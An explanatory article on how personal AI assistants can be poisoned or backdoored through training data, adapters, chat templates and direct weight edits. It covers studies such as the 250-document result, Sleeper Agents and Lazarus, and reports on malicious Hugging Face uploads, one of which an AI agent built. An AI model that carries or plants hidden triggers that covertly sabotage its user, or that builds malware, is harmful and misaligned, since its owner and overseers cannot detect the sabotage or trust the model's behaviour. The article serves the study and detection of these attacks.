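# Model poisoning and training-data corruption in personal AI assistants, and how they are detected

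## How a personal assistant gets its behaviour, and who can change it

A personal AI assistant is an AI system that serves one person, has access to their files, messages or accounts, and adapts to that person over time. It is built around a language model, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from billions of stored numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model, which means running many examples through it and adjusting the weights a little after each batch. Anyone who can choose some of the examples, or alter the file that stores the weights, can therefore change what the assistant does. Security researchers call such deliberate interference "poisoning".

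The owner of a small business might run a personal assistant on her laptop. She downloads a free model, adds a small file that adapts it to business correspondence, and connects it to her mailbox. Each morning the assistant sorts the new mail, drafts replies and updates its notes on her clients. Plenty of people now run something similar. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenClaw, an open-source program released in November 2025 that links a language model to its user's files, command line and messaging apps. It has more than 330,000 stars, a rough measure of interest, on the code-sharing site GitHub. OpenClaw can use a model in the cloud, but the assistant in this example uses one stored on the laptop.

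### From web text to a file on a laptop

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model processes an enormous body of text and its weights change until it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) well. Apple (2025) reports using roughly 14 trillion tokens to train a model with about 3 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone. Much of that text came from a web crawl that spans hundreds of billions of pages. Nobody reads all of it. Automatic filters select what to keep, and Apple has moved from hand-written filter rules towards filters that are themselves trained models.

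A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably follow requests. Developers fix this with instruction training, in which the model learns from example requests paired with good answers, and then with preference training. In its usual form, preference training has people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the main model to give answers that the second model scores highly. The datasets for both stages are far smaller than the pretraining text, and many hired or volunteer contributors may write them. The developer then publishes a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights. People who build on this model call it their base model.

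The laptop's owner wants a model that writes like a business correspondent, and retraining all the weights would cost too much. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced the method most relevant to her. A model's weights sit in large tables, or matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and k columns, they froze W and trained two thin matrices beside it, B with d rows and r columns, and A with r rows and k columns. The adapted matrix is

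W' = W + BA

where the rank r is much smaller than d or k. The pair of thin matrices, one pair for each adapted W, makes up an adapter. B starts at zero, so an untrained adapter changes nothing.

W holds d × k numbers, while the adapter holds only r × (d + k). The adapter is *low-rank*, meaning that B has few columns and A has few rows. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a width of 4,096 and a rank of 8 as examples. A square matrix of that width has 16,777,216 entries, and its adapter has 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, about 0.4% as many. For GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, Hu and colleagues adapted only some of the matrices and cut the file saved for each task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. They also found that a rank of one or two could be enough, even where the full matrix had a rank of 12,288. A small file can therefore change how a very large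 model behaves, which is as useful to an attacker as it is to the owner.

A user can keep an adapter separate or merge it into the base model by computing W + BA once and saving the result. The merged model has the same shape as the base model and runs at the same speed. Anyone who still has B and A can recover W by subtracting BA from the merged weights, but an owner who has only the merged file cannot.

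The next step is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on a personal device. A model of 3 billion weights takes 6 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 1.5 gigabytes at 4 bits. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), flagship phones can run models of up to roughly 4 billion weights at 4 bits. Apple reports using 2-bit quantisation, which it applies during training so that the model adjusts to the coarser numbers. Rounding changes most weights slightly, so a model that somebody quantised after release does not have exactly the same weights as the one its developer tested.

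Fine-tuning a model, merging an adapter into it and quantising it all count as local adaptation when done on or for one user's device. Unlike these, the memory store leaves the model's weights unchanged. It holds notes and past conversations outside the model. When a request arrives, the assistant's software looks up the entries that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. This is how the laptop assistant can take account of one client's dislike of phone calls, which is recorded in a note. Wang and colleagues explain that OpenClaw typically stores recent conversations in a small local database and lasting knowledge, such as the user's preferences, in a second one that finds entries by similarity of meaning.

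Commercial products have most of these layers too. In June 2026 Apple described its third generation of models. It trained them on public, licensed, purchased and synthetic data, refined them with example answers and reinforcement learning, and then compressed them for its own chips. Apple says it does not use its customers' private data or interactions to train these models. The assistant on the laptop has no such restriction, so if its owner lets it retrain its adapter on her mailbox every week, text from strangers affects the weights.

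### Poisoning, and two things that resemble it

Data poisoning means placing chosen examples in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. Model poisoning means corrupting the model's weights, either through poisoned training or by editing them directly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, uses "model poisoning" more narrowly, for attacks by someone who controls the model, and treats data poisoning separately. Under the broader definition, the two overlap because poisoned data corrupts the weights.

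Some poisoning makes a model worse, and its owner can notice that from ordinary test scores. A backdoor is harder to notice because it is a hidden behaviour that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The condition is called the trigger, and it may be a word, a topic, a date or a voice. The behaviour it sets off is called the payload. Suppose somebody trained the laptop's model to describe every invoice from one supplier as already approved. The supplier's name is the trigger and the false approval is the payload. The owner could use the assistant for a year without seeing anything odd if that supplier never wrote to her.

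*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) explains why ordinary testing misses a backdoor. In its scenario, a user gets a model from an untrusted trainer and accepts it only if it is accurate enough on her own private test examples. The attacker wants the model to pass that test but give a wrong answer whenever an input contains the trigger. Her test examples almost certainly lack the trigger, so the model passes. In the paper's demonstration, a classifier read ordinary street signs normally but mistook a stop sign with a small sticker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note, for a speed-limit sign.

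Malware inside a model file is a separate problem. Some files can carry program code along with the weights, and loading such a file can run the attacker's code on the laptop. In an account of its research on finding backdoors, Microsoft treats this as conventional software tampering, for which malware scanners are the first line of defence. These scanners can't detect a backdoor, because it contains no code and its weights look like any others. The owner can therefore take a clean scan to mean that the file is safe to open, but can infer very little from it about how the model will behave.

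Prompt injection needs no access to the model file or the training data. The attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as an email the assistant has to summarise. Vassilev and colleagues point out that language models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so a sentence in a stranger's message can pass for a request from the owner. The attack does not change the weights, and its influence ends once the message leaves the model's input, unless the assistant has already copied part of it into its memory store. If the assistant later retrains on the mailbox, the same email becomes training data and the injection becomes a poisoning attack.

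### How researchers score attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoored model produces the payload. If 100 emails contain the supplier's invoices and the assistant calls the invoices approved in 97 of those emails, the rate is 97%. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs, without the trigger, that the model handles correctly. An attacker wants both numbers high, because the user would notice a drop in clean accuracy. Gu and colleagues' backdoored model lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on ordinary images of street signs.

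The corresponding numbers for a detector are the detection rate, the share of poisoned models or inputs it flags, and the false-positive rate, the share of clean ones it flags. Spam filters can be measured the same way. In *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*, Graham-Cumming (2006) ran a filter over 10,075 of his own emails. It missed about seven of the 3,417 spam messages, a detection rate of 99.80%, and flagged about four of the 6,658 legitimate ones, a false-positive rate of 0.06%.

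Low false-positive rates matter most when poisoned models are rare. If 10 models in a collection of 10,000 have a backdoor, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-positive rate will flag 9 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false. An owner deciding whether to act on a warning therefore needs to know the detector's false-positive rate as well as its detection rate.

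### From spam filters to language models

Spam filters were the first personal software to face this problem on a large scale, since many of them learned from how their owners sorted mail. In *A Linguistics-Based Attack on Personalised Statistical E-mail Classifiers*, Stern, Mason and Shepherd (2004) added common English words to spam so that a filter trained on it would treat those words as signs of junk. The share of flagged messages that really were spam fell from 85% to 67% in one version of the filter and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming reviewed this and other work in 2006 and judged such poisoning real, but either impractical or possible to defeat. In 2008, however, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* that controlling 1% of the training messages could make the SpamBayes filter useless. Vassilev and colleagues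 list the Twitter chatbot Tay as the first real-world poisoning case. Microsoft released it in 2016 and withdrew it within a day, after users had changed its behaviour through conversation. A year later, *BadNets* introduced backdoors in image classifiers. Work on language models followed, and by March 2025 the NIST taxonomy cited poisoned instruction data, poisoned preference data and backdoors that persisted through later safety training. The same year, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute planted a backdoor with only 250 documents.

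### Who can write to which layer

Vassilev and colleagues sort attackers by what they control, such as part of the training data, the model's weights, or the documents a model reads while it works. Each kind of control over the laptop assistant belongs to identifiable people. Web authors unintentionally supply most of the pretraining text, and data suppliers sell or donate the rest. Insiders are staff at the developer or at one of its suppliers. Hub uploaders post models and adapters on public sites such as Hugging Face, where the owner found hers. Unless an upload comes with provenance, a checkable record of where it came from and what was done to it, she has to rely on the uploader's claims about what the file contains.

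| Layer | Who can write to it | How long a change lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Web authors, data suppliers, insiders | Until the developer trains a new model; every version built on the old one can inherit it |
| Instruction and preference data | Data suppliers, hired or volunteer contributors, insiders | Until the developer repeats this stage; versions built on the model can inherit it |
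| Base model checkpoint | Insiders, hub uploaders who post copies | Until the owner replaces the file |
| Adapter | Hub uploaders, the user; senders of mail, if it trains on the mailbox | Until the user removes it; if merged, as long as the merged file stays in use |
| Quantised file | Whoever ran the conversion: an insider, a hub uploader or the user | Until the owner replaces the file |
| Memory store | The user; senders of mail and web authors, through the notes the assistant takes | Until someone deletes the entry |
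| Text the model is reading now (prompt injection) | Senders of mail, web authors, the user | Until the text leaves the model's input |

Tampering at the levels in the upper rows affects the most people. A backdoor in a popular base model reaches every laptop that uses it, and it may survive later changes to the model. Vassilev and colleagues cite attacks in which the backdoor persisted after users fine-tuned the model. But because thousands of people have the same file, one careful examination could serve them all.

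Senders of mail appear in three of the rows, and they need only the owner's address. How much they can achieve depends on how she has set up the assistant. If it only reads their messages, they can affect one task. If it takes notes, they can affect later tasks until she finds the note. If it retrains its adapter on the mailbox, their text can alter the weights, and deleting the message afterwards does not undo the change.

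## Poisoned training data

The backdoor in the laptop example made the model describe every invoice from one supplier as already approved. An attacker could plant this backdoor by poisoning the training data, without touching the model file. Experiments published since 2025 suggest that a few hundred poisoned examples can be enough to plant a simple payload, even when the dataset is very large.

### How a few examples create a hidden condition

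During training, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually comes next more probable. The error, called the loss, is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to that token. A low probability therefore means a large loss and usually a large adjustment.

Suppose a training set contains thousands of ordinary invoices, correctly labeled by whether the client has approved them, and a small number of invoices from one supplier that are always labeled "approved". At first the model treats the supplier's name like any other and gives "approved" a low probability on many of the poisoned examples, so the training program adjusts the weights. Making "approved" more likely for every invoice would help on the poisoned examples but cause errors on thousands of ordinary ones, and later batches would reverse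 the change. The program can instead make "approved" more likely only when the supplier's name is present. This lowers the loss on the poisoned examples and changes almost nothing elsewhere, because the other invoices never mention that supplier. The ordinary invoices in later batches therefore don't reverse this change, and each new poisoned example strengthens it.

The total loss has two parts:

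L = Σ(clean) −log p(y | x) + Σ(poisoned) −log p(y* | x + t)

Here x is an ordinary input, y is its correct answer, t is the trigger, and y* is the payload. Training lowers the total of the two sums. The model can make both sums small only if its answer depends on whether t is present, and this dependence is the backdoor.

A poisoned model can respond to part of its trigger as well as the whole. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained small models to classify text, with "James Bond" as a trigger that reversed the answer. About 3% of the training examples contained the trigger. In a Llama model with 3 billion weights, the full name produced the attacker's answer 87% of the time, "James" alone 43% and "Bond" alone 41%. Reversing the two words also weakened the effect. An unrelated name gave the wrong answer about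 20% of the time, which was the model's normal error rate. Ordinary accuracy therefore did not reveal the backdoor, but someone who happened to try half of the trigger might have noticed the higher error rate.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Until 2025, researchers studying poisoned pretraining usually assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. For a dataset of 260 billion tokens, that means 260 million poisoned tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. This assumption made larger models seem safer, because developers train them on more text and the attacker would have to write more to reach the same percentage.

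Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested the assumption by fixing the number of poisoned documents instead. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The usual amount of training data was about 20 tokens per weight, a common rule for matching data to model size, but they also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They trained each of the 24 combinations three times with different random seeds, for 72 models in all.

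A successfully poisoned model would write normally until it encountered the trigger, then produce random text. A backdoor could do worse, but this behavior is practical for an experiment. According to Anthropic's account of the work, researchers can measure it directly in a pretrained model, whereas a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code, for example, shows up reliably only after more training.

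They measured gibberish with perplexity, which expresses how improbable a piece of text is to a model. For a text of n tokens to which the model gives probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log pᵢ)

If every token had a probability of 1/20, the perplexity would be 20. Perplexity is low for fluent text and high for random text. The researchers had each model continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger, then compared the two perplexities. When perplexity was more than 50 higher with the trigger, the text was visibly degraded.

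With 100 poisoned documents the attack failed at every size. With 250 it succeeded at every size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them come to 420,000 tokens. In the largest model's dataset that is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens on which the smallest model trained. The poison was more than twenty times as concentrated as in the largest model's data, but this gave the attacker no advantage. In Anthropic's charts of the runs with 250 documents, the smallest model responded to the trigger last and most weakly. With 500 documents, the curves for the four model sizes nearly coincide. "Near-constant" is a fair description of the number of documents needed, but 250 may not be the exact threshold, because the researchers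 tested nothing between 100 and 250.

A second experiment tested more directly whether the number or the percentage of poisoned examples matters. Souly and colleagues took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and trained it further on data that was 0.1% to 5% poisoned examples. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Attack success rates were similar for models trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the percentage. However, the attack required more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, perhaps because success depends on the number of separate adjustments to the weights.

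The invoice example suggests why the clean data matters so little. Clean text that never contains the trigger does little to weaken the association, and adding more of it weakens the association only slowly. Larger models also tend to learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution.

### Poisoning the smaller datasets

Souly and colleagues ran the same kind of test on instruction training, which uses much smaller datasets. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion weights, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. The attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly changed when they varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The models still refused harmful requests that lacked the trigger, including most of those with a similar-looking phrase in its place, and they scored close to models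 trained on clean data on standard tests.

They found the same pattern in GPT-3.5-turbo, which they could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, without access to the weights. Tan, Huang and Li (2025), in *The 'Sure' Trap*, also saw the attack's success rate level off beyond about 50 poisoned examples in fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000. One persistent correspondent can easily send 50 messages to a mailbox that is used to train a model.

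### Later tests, and what the number does not cover

Souly and colleagues are cautious about how widely their result applies. Their largest model had 13 billion weights, far fewer than today's leading models, though it still appears to be the largest in any published test of this kind. Their payloads were also simple. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant backdoors that insert flaws into code or bypass safety rules.

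*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) tested a more dangerous payload, a command that downloads and runs a program of the attacker's choice. The researchers trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights from scratch, then turned them into agents that run commands on a computer. Poisoned text made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and all the later training data was clean.

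In one version, the trigger was a kind of file path that could occur in a user's own request. The finished agent produced the payload for 13.1% of test requests at the smallest model size, 51.9% at the middle size and 92.7% at the largest. In the other version, the trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads, and the rates were 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%. The poisoned agents never produced the payload on ordinary command-line tasks. Before agent training, the poisoned models' average score on general tests was within one point of a clean model's at every size.

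These success rates are higher than single-attempt rates would be, because the researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt contained the payload. An agent with a 2% chance on each independent attempt would reach 48% by this measure, since 1 − 0.98³² ≈ 0.48. The researchers argue that the measure suits a real attack, in which many users encounter the trigger many times.

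The experiment also shows why 250 is not a universal figure. When Hu and colleagues cut the poison to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, the 4-billion-weight agent produced the payload for only 1.4% of requests with the rare trigger. This result came from a single run, and the agent had gone through several stages of clean training that the gibberish models had not, so the two figures are not directly comparable. All the models also trained on the same 100 billion tokens, so the number of poisoned documents and their percentage always changed together, and the experiment can't show which of them matters for this payload. It does suggest that larger models are more vulnerable, at least up to 4 billion weights.

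Poisoning that aims to make a model worse at everything follows different arithmetic. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted part of the training text and measured how much perplexity on clean text rose compared with a matched clean model. If ε is the poisoned share of the data, the relative rise was roughly

Δ ≈ C εᵃ

where C and a depend on the size of the model and how long it has trained. A simple theory would predict a = 2. A well-trained model sits at the bottom of a valley in the loss, where the ground is nearly flat, so moving the weights a distance proportional to ε raises the loss by only about ε². The measured exponents were not whole numbers. The researchers show that this can happen when rare examples carry much of what the model has to learn. For an attacker the practical point is simpler. General damage depends on the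 share of the data, so clean text does dilute it, and a saboteur has to keep pace with the growth of the whole dataset. Somebody planting a simple backdoor apparently does not.

### How a stranger's text reaches a training set

In all these studies, the researchers put the poison into the training data themselves. Anthropic argues that this step is the main obstacle for an outside attacker, because an attacker who was sure that a developer would use a single page could always make that page longer.

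As Souly and colleagues recount, Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that outsiders could poison training data in practice. They estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, which would amount to about 0.27% of Dolma, a large open dataset for pretraining. Another of their methods exploited datasets distributed as lists of web addresses. Some of the listed domains have expired, and whoever buys one controls what the next person to download the dataset gets from that domain.

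Wikipedia is only a small part of models' training data, however. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) report in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a newer version of the dataset. They studied public comment sections instead, because these let strangers add text to pages all over the web. To avoid harming real sites, they used saved pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive behind many training sets. They replaced existing comments with their own text and ran the pages through the same extraction and filtering steps that Dolma 3's developers use.

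They found comments on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Three sets of filters followed, for basic tidiness, language and quality, which passed 28.8%, 40.4% and 47.1% of what reached them. Together the filters let through 5.5%, and the chance that a planted text on a randomly chosen page ends up in the training set is

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

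An attacker who picked pages at random would have to try about 190,000 of them to place 250 documents. That is a lot of work for a person, but automated posting could do it. Graf and colleagues also analyzed web advertisements and found that poisoning through them fails, because the page the crawler saves does not include the advertisement's text.

The 0.13% figure is an estimate for one pipeline. Companies may crawl and filter differently, and some sites will block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not show. Still, the filters were not much of an obstacle, because they evaluate whole documents and one planted comment does little to lower the overall quality of a decent article.

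### Attempts outside the laboratory

People are already publishing text to influence language models. The best-documented case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual model, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024. The network published over 3.6 million articles that year. Because it made little effort to attract human readers, investigators concluded that its main aim seemed to be to fill the training data of language models, a tactic they named "LLM grooming". TildeOpen's developers responded by removing the network's sites from their training data.

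A 2025 audit by the monitoring organisation NewsGuard found that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false stories in about a third of their answers. A story may have shaped a chatbot's weights during training, or the chatbot may have found it by searching the web while answering. Counting repetitions cannot show which happened.

Studies from 2026 mostly point to search as the cause. For *LLM grooming, measured*, Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026) collected 18,263 answers from four AI search assistants during the Latvian parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced in 34.6% of their Russian answers, 9.8% of their English answers and 4.0% of their Latvian ones. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The rate did not rise as the election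 approached. The researchers attributed the differences mainly to how the assistants choose sources, not to a coordinated campaign.

The Global Disinformation Index, a research organisation, studied topics that the mainstream press hardly covers. Its *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports that two models repeated disputed or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of their answers on contested subjects. Here too the claims came in through web search, because there was little else to find on these topics. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models. About one in six supported or amplified the claims of a Russian propaganda organisation under EU sanctions, according to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report on the study. Demos uses the term "RAG poisoning" for placing false material where a searching chatbot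 will find it. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, which adds retrieved text to a model's input.

There is less evidence that other campaigns have affected chatbots. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* (2026) describes a fake American think tank's website that published about a hundred reports and more than half a million words in nine days. An advertising firm built the site, and the Israeli government paid the firm nearly a million dollars through subcontracts. The apparent aim was to get chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments, but the column does not report whether any did.

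Some campaigners want to damage the models themselves. Poison Fountain, which started in January 2026, offers website owners an endless supply of corrupted text, much of it faulty code, to hide in their pages for AI crawlers to collect. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reported that nobody yet knew how many sites would join or how easily AI companies could filter out the material. If the relationship that Halder and colleagues measured holds for this kind of text, a handful of sites will have very little effect. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning had 46,000 followers by August, when AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) credited such groups with one success, in which DuckDuckGo's AI search summary falsely told users that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This was another error in a search summary, so it is not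 evidence about the effects of poisoned training data.

None of these reports establishes that planted text changed the weights of a commercial model, though it may have. To show that it did, a researcher would need to compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the text, which outsiders can rarely do. Only the search route is supported by evidence. It could expose the laptop's owner to planted text whenever her assistant looks something up, even if the model's training data was clean.

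### Whether later training removes a backdoor

A backdoor planted in pretraining still has to survive the developer's later training. Instruction and preference training change the weights again, and are partly meant to stop harmful behaviour.

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024) gave the first widely known evidence that this may not be enough. According to Souly and colleagues, the researchers trained two kinds of backdoor into a model from Anthropic's Claude family, and these survived standard safety training. The backdoors were most persistent in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. One backdoor made the model insert vulnerabilities into code. But the researchers planted the backdoors by fine-tuning, which an outsider who can only publish web pages cannot do.

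Results are mixed on whether backdoors planted in pretraining data survive later training. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the data for models of up to 7 billion weights. A backdoor that made the models produce gibberish survived both instruction and preference training, but one that made them comply with harmful requests mostly did not. A plausible reason is that safety training teaches models to refuse harmful requests, which counteracts the second backdoor even when the trigger is absent, but includes nothing to counteract gibberish after an obscure phrase. Souly and colleagues, however, report in an appendix that their pretraining backdoors did not persist through later training. Hu and colleagues mistakenly cite the study as evidence that such backdoors persist. This mistake matters because the study's widely repeated figure of 250 documents applies to models fresh from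 pretraining, and nobody has shown that so few documents can compromise a finished assistant.

Hu and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that a backdoor can survive further training. They trained their agents on clean data in three stages: instruction training, preference training and then reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training program rewards success. In the agent with 4 billion weights, with the ordinary file path as the trigger, the attack success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. However, the payload was one fixed command, and the researchers leave open whether a backdoor that adapts its behaviour to the situation would last as well.

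Size had the opposite effect in experiments by Graf and colleagues, who planted a preference for one company over its competitor, with no trigger, in models of 65 million to 1.3 billion weights. With 0.1% poisoned data, pretrained models of every size chose the favoured company about 19 percentage points more often than clean ones did. After instruction training, the gap was 7.4 points in the smallest model and 2.6 in the largest. A planted opinion about a well-known company may be easier to disturb than a planted response to a rare trigger, because ordinary training text often mentions such companies. The models were also much smaller than most of those Hu and colleagues used. Neither experiment shows what happens in models of the size people now use every day.

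Further training on clean data can also weaken a backdoor, even when that isn't its purpose. When Souly and colleagues continued to train their poisoned Pythia models on clean text, the German-switching backdoor faded slowly. In one run the decline was roughly logarithmic, meaning each further drop of the same size took several times as much training as the one before. How fast the backdoor faded depended on how the poisoned examples had been spread through the earlier data, but the researchers could not explain why. Phrases that resembled the trigger stopped working much sooner than the trigger itself, so a partly faded backdoor can be harder to find by accident than a fresh one.

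Training on clean data can also activate a backdoor. In the agents that Hu and colleagues built, the attack success rate was low straight after pretraining because the model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests and gives commands. The backdoor began to work once instruction training on clean data taught the model that format. Tests of the pretrained checkpoint alone would have shown little sign of the backdoor.

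## Tampered checkpoints and adapters

An attacker who poisons pretraining data has to get text past a developer's filters and hope that the backdoor survives the rest of training. Publishing a model avoids both problems, because the uploader controls every weight and every other file in the download and can test a backdoor before releasing it. The laptop's owner downloaded both her model and her adapter from a public hub, so up to two strangers have had this kind of control over her assistant.

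A downloaded model probably contains more than weights. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that people usually share models for local use as GGUF files, and that every GGUF file includes a chat template, a short script that arranges each conversation into the format the model expects. Other downloads come with configuration files and program code. An attacker can tamper with any of these parts, and a check that works for one may be useless for another.

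### Program code in the download

The simplest attack is to upload malware disguised as a model. On 24 November 2026, a new account on the Hugging Face hub published what looked like a small Llama model. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), which draws on research by the security company JFrog, the files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys, and no weights. The program could start in three ways, one of which was to run as soon as somebody loaded the model with a setting that permits bundled code.

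Fourteen seconds after the upload, the program ran on the machine that had built it and posted that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. JFrog could tell from those secrets that an AI agent had done the work. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, posted another model with no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day, and JFrog found no sign that the program had reached anyone else.

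A month earlier, the Russian news report *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) described imitations of the open model Qwen2 that used people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. One of the most popular imitations contained no neural network. A high download count is therefore poor evidence that an upload is safe or contains a model.

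Malware scanners are suited to this kind of attack, and an owner can block at least one of the routes that JFrog found by never letting a loader run bundled code.

### Instructions in the chat template

Düzgün searched all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which people had downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November 2026. Two of them, from one account, had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file that programs running the model never read. The trojan did nothing by itself, but on 26 November the uploader changed the chat template so that the model began every reply with a command to unpack and start the trojan, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026). Three models from a second account used the template to instruct any coding agent with command-line access to download and run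 a script when a user's message contained a common phrase.

In these cases the attacker did not need to change the weights. The model wrote the command because the template had added instructions to its input, much like a prompt injection that applies to every conversation. Software that examines weights would find nothing wrong. A malware scanner might find the trojan but would probably not flag a sentence in a template. However, a template is short and readable, so a person or a program can inspect it directly, which nobody can do with billions of weights.

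The title of Düzgün's article overstates the number of victims by counting every download. Anyone who downloaded the first two models before 26 November got the trojan without the instruction that starts it, and the command does no harm unless a user or an agent runs it. But because the change came late, an owner could have inspected the original template, found nothing, and then received the harmful one in an update. Signing would not have helped much either, since a signature can show that a file is unchanged since its publisher signed it, and here the publisher was the attacker.

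Dobler (2026) reported in *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware* that Hugging Face has since blocked the five models. Five in 3.27 million is about one in 650,000, but this is not an estimate of how many models have backdoors in their weights, because Düzgün was looking for tampered templates and data hidden at the end of files.

### A backdoor in seven neurons

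An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model's weights without adding a program to the file or an instruction to the template. In October 2025, Trodet (2025), in *LLM Poisoning [1/3]*, warned users of local models that very small edits to the weights could do this. In *Lazare, veni foras*, published in November 2026, Microsoft researchers Zeng, Severi and colleagues showed how small the edit could be, using a method called Lazarus.

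The method depends on how a language model's neurons work. As the model processes text, it keeps a long list of numbers that represents what it has read so far. Each layer of the model updates the list, and part of each update comes from thousands of neurons. A neuron calculates how strongly to respond to the current list, then adds a fixed pattern to the list in proportion to that response:

h′ = h + Σ aᵢ(h) vᵢ

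Here h is the list before the update, aᵢ(h) is the response of neuron i, and vᵢ is the pattern that neuron adds. In the last layer, these patterns directly affect which token the model writes next.

For some neurons, aᵢ stays close to zero on almost any text, and deleting them barely changes the model's predictions. Lazarus rewrites the weights of a few such neurons and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The edited neurons still do almost nothing on ordinary text, but when the trigger appears they respond strongly and push the model towards tokens the attacker chose. Each edited neuron supplies one token, and they respond one after another until the model has written a whole command.

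According to TechRadar's *Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code*, Dimitris Papailiopoulos of Microsoft had asked Anthropic's Claude to investigate whether someone could backdoor a model without retraining it. Zeng and colleagues credit Claude Code with discovering the central idea on its own, which was that an attacker could edit and chain dormant neurons to create the backdoor. An attacker may therefore need less expertise than the method suggests.

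The team got its best results on Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an 8-billion-weight model that operates a computer's command line. They edited seven of the more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer, using 23 recorded agent sessions to fit the new weights. When the trigger appeared in a test session, the edited model wrote the command at least 98.8% of the time. It never did so in the sessions without the trigger that the team checked.

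Results were weaker on Qwen3.6-27B, a larger model. With six edited neurons and 23 sessions, the success rate was 51.0%. It rose to 83.7% with 2,393 sessions, so part of the weakness came from too few examples. The paper also covers a third model, Gemma-4-31B-IT. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) gives a range of 51% to 99.5% for the two larger models, depending on the set-up. Three models are too few to show whether size offers any protection.

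Most of these figures come from recorded sessions, in which the researchers scored what the model would write at a given point. Nemotron also produced the command in about 99% of triggered sessions when it wrote freely. In one of these set-ups, the command also appeared in 0.14% of sessions without the trigger, or about one in 700. At that rate, an assistant that handled 20 tasks a day would produce the command without the trigger about once every five weeks. The main test found no such leakage, which is a good result for the attacker but doesn't guarantee that the backdoor would stay hidden for a year.

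The test command was harmless and only printed a marker. The success rates show how often the model wrote the command, and a complete attack would involve further steps that could fail. The edit also worked less well with an agent format that the researchers had not used for fitting, where an edited model produced exactly the right action 40% of the time.

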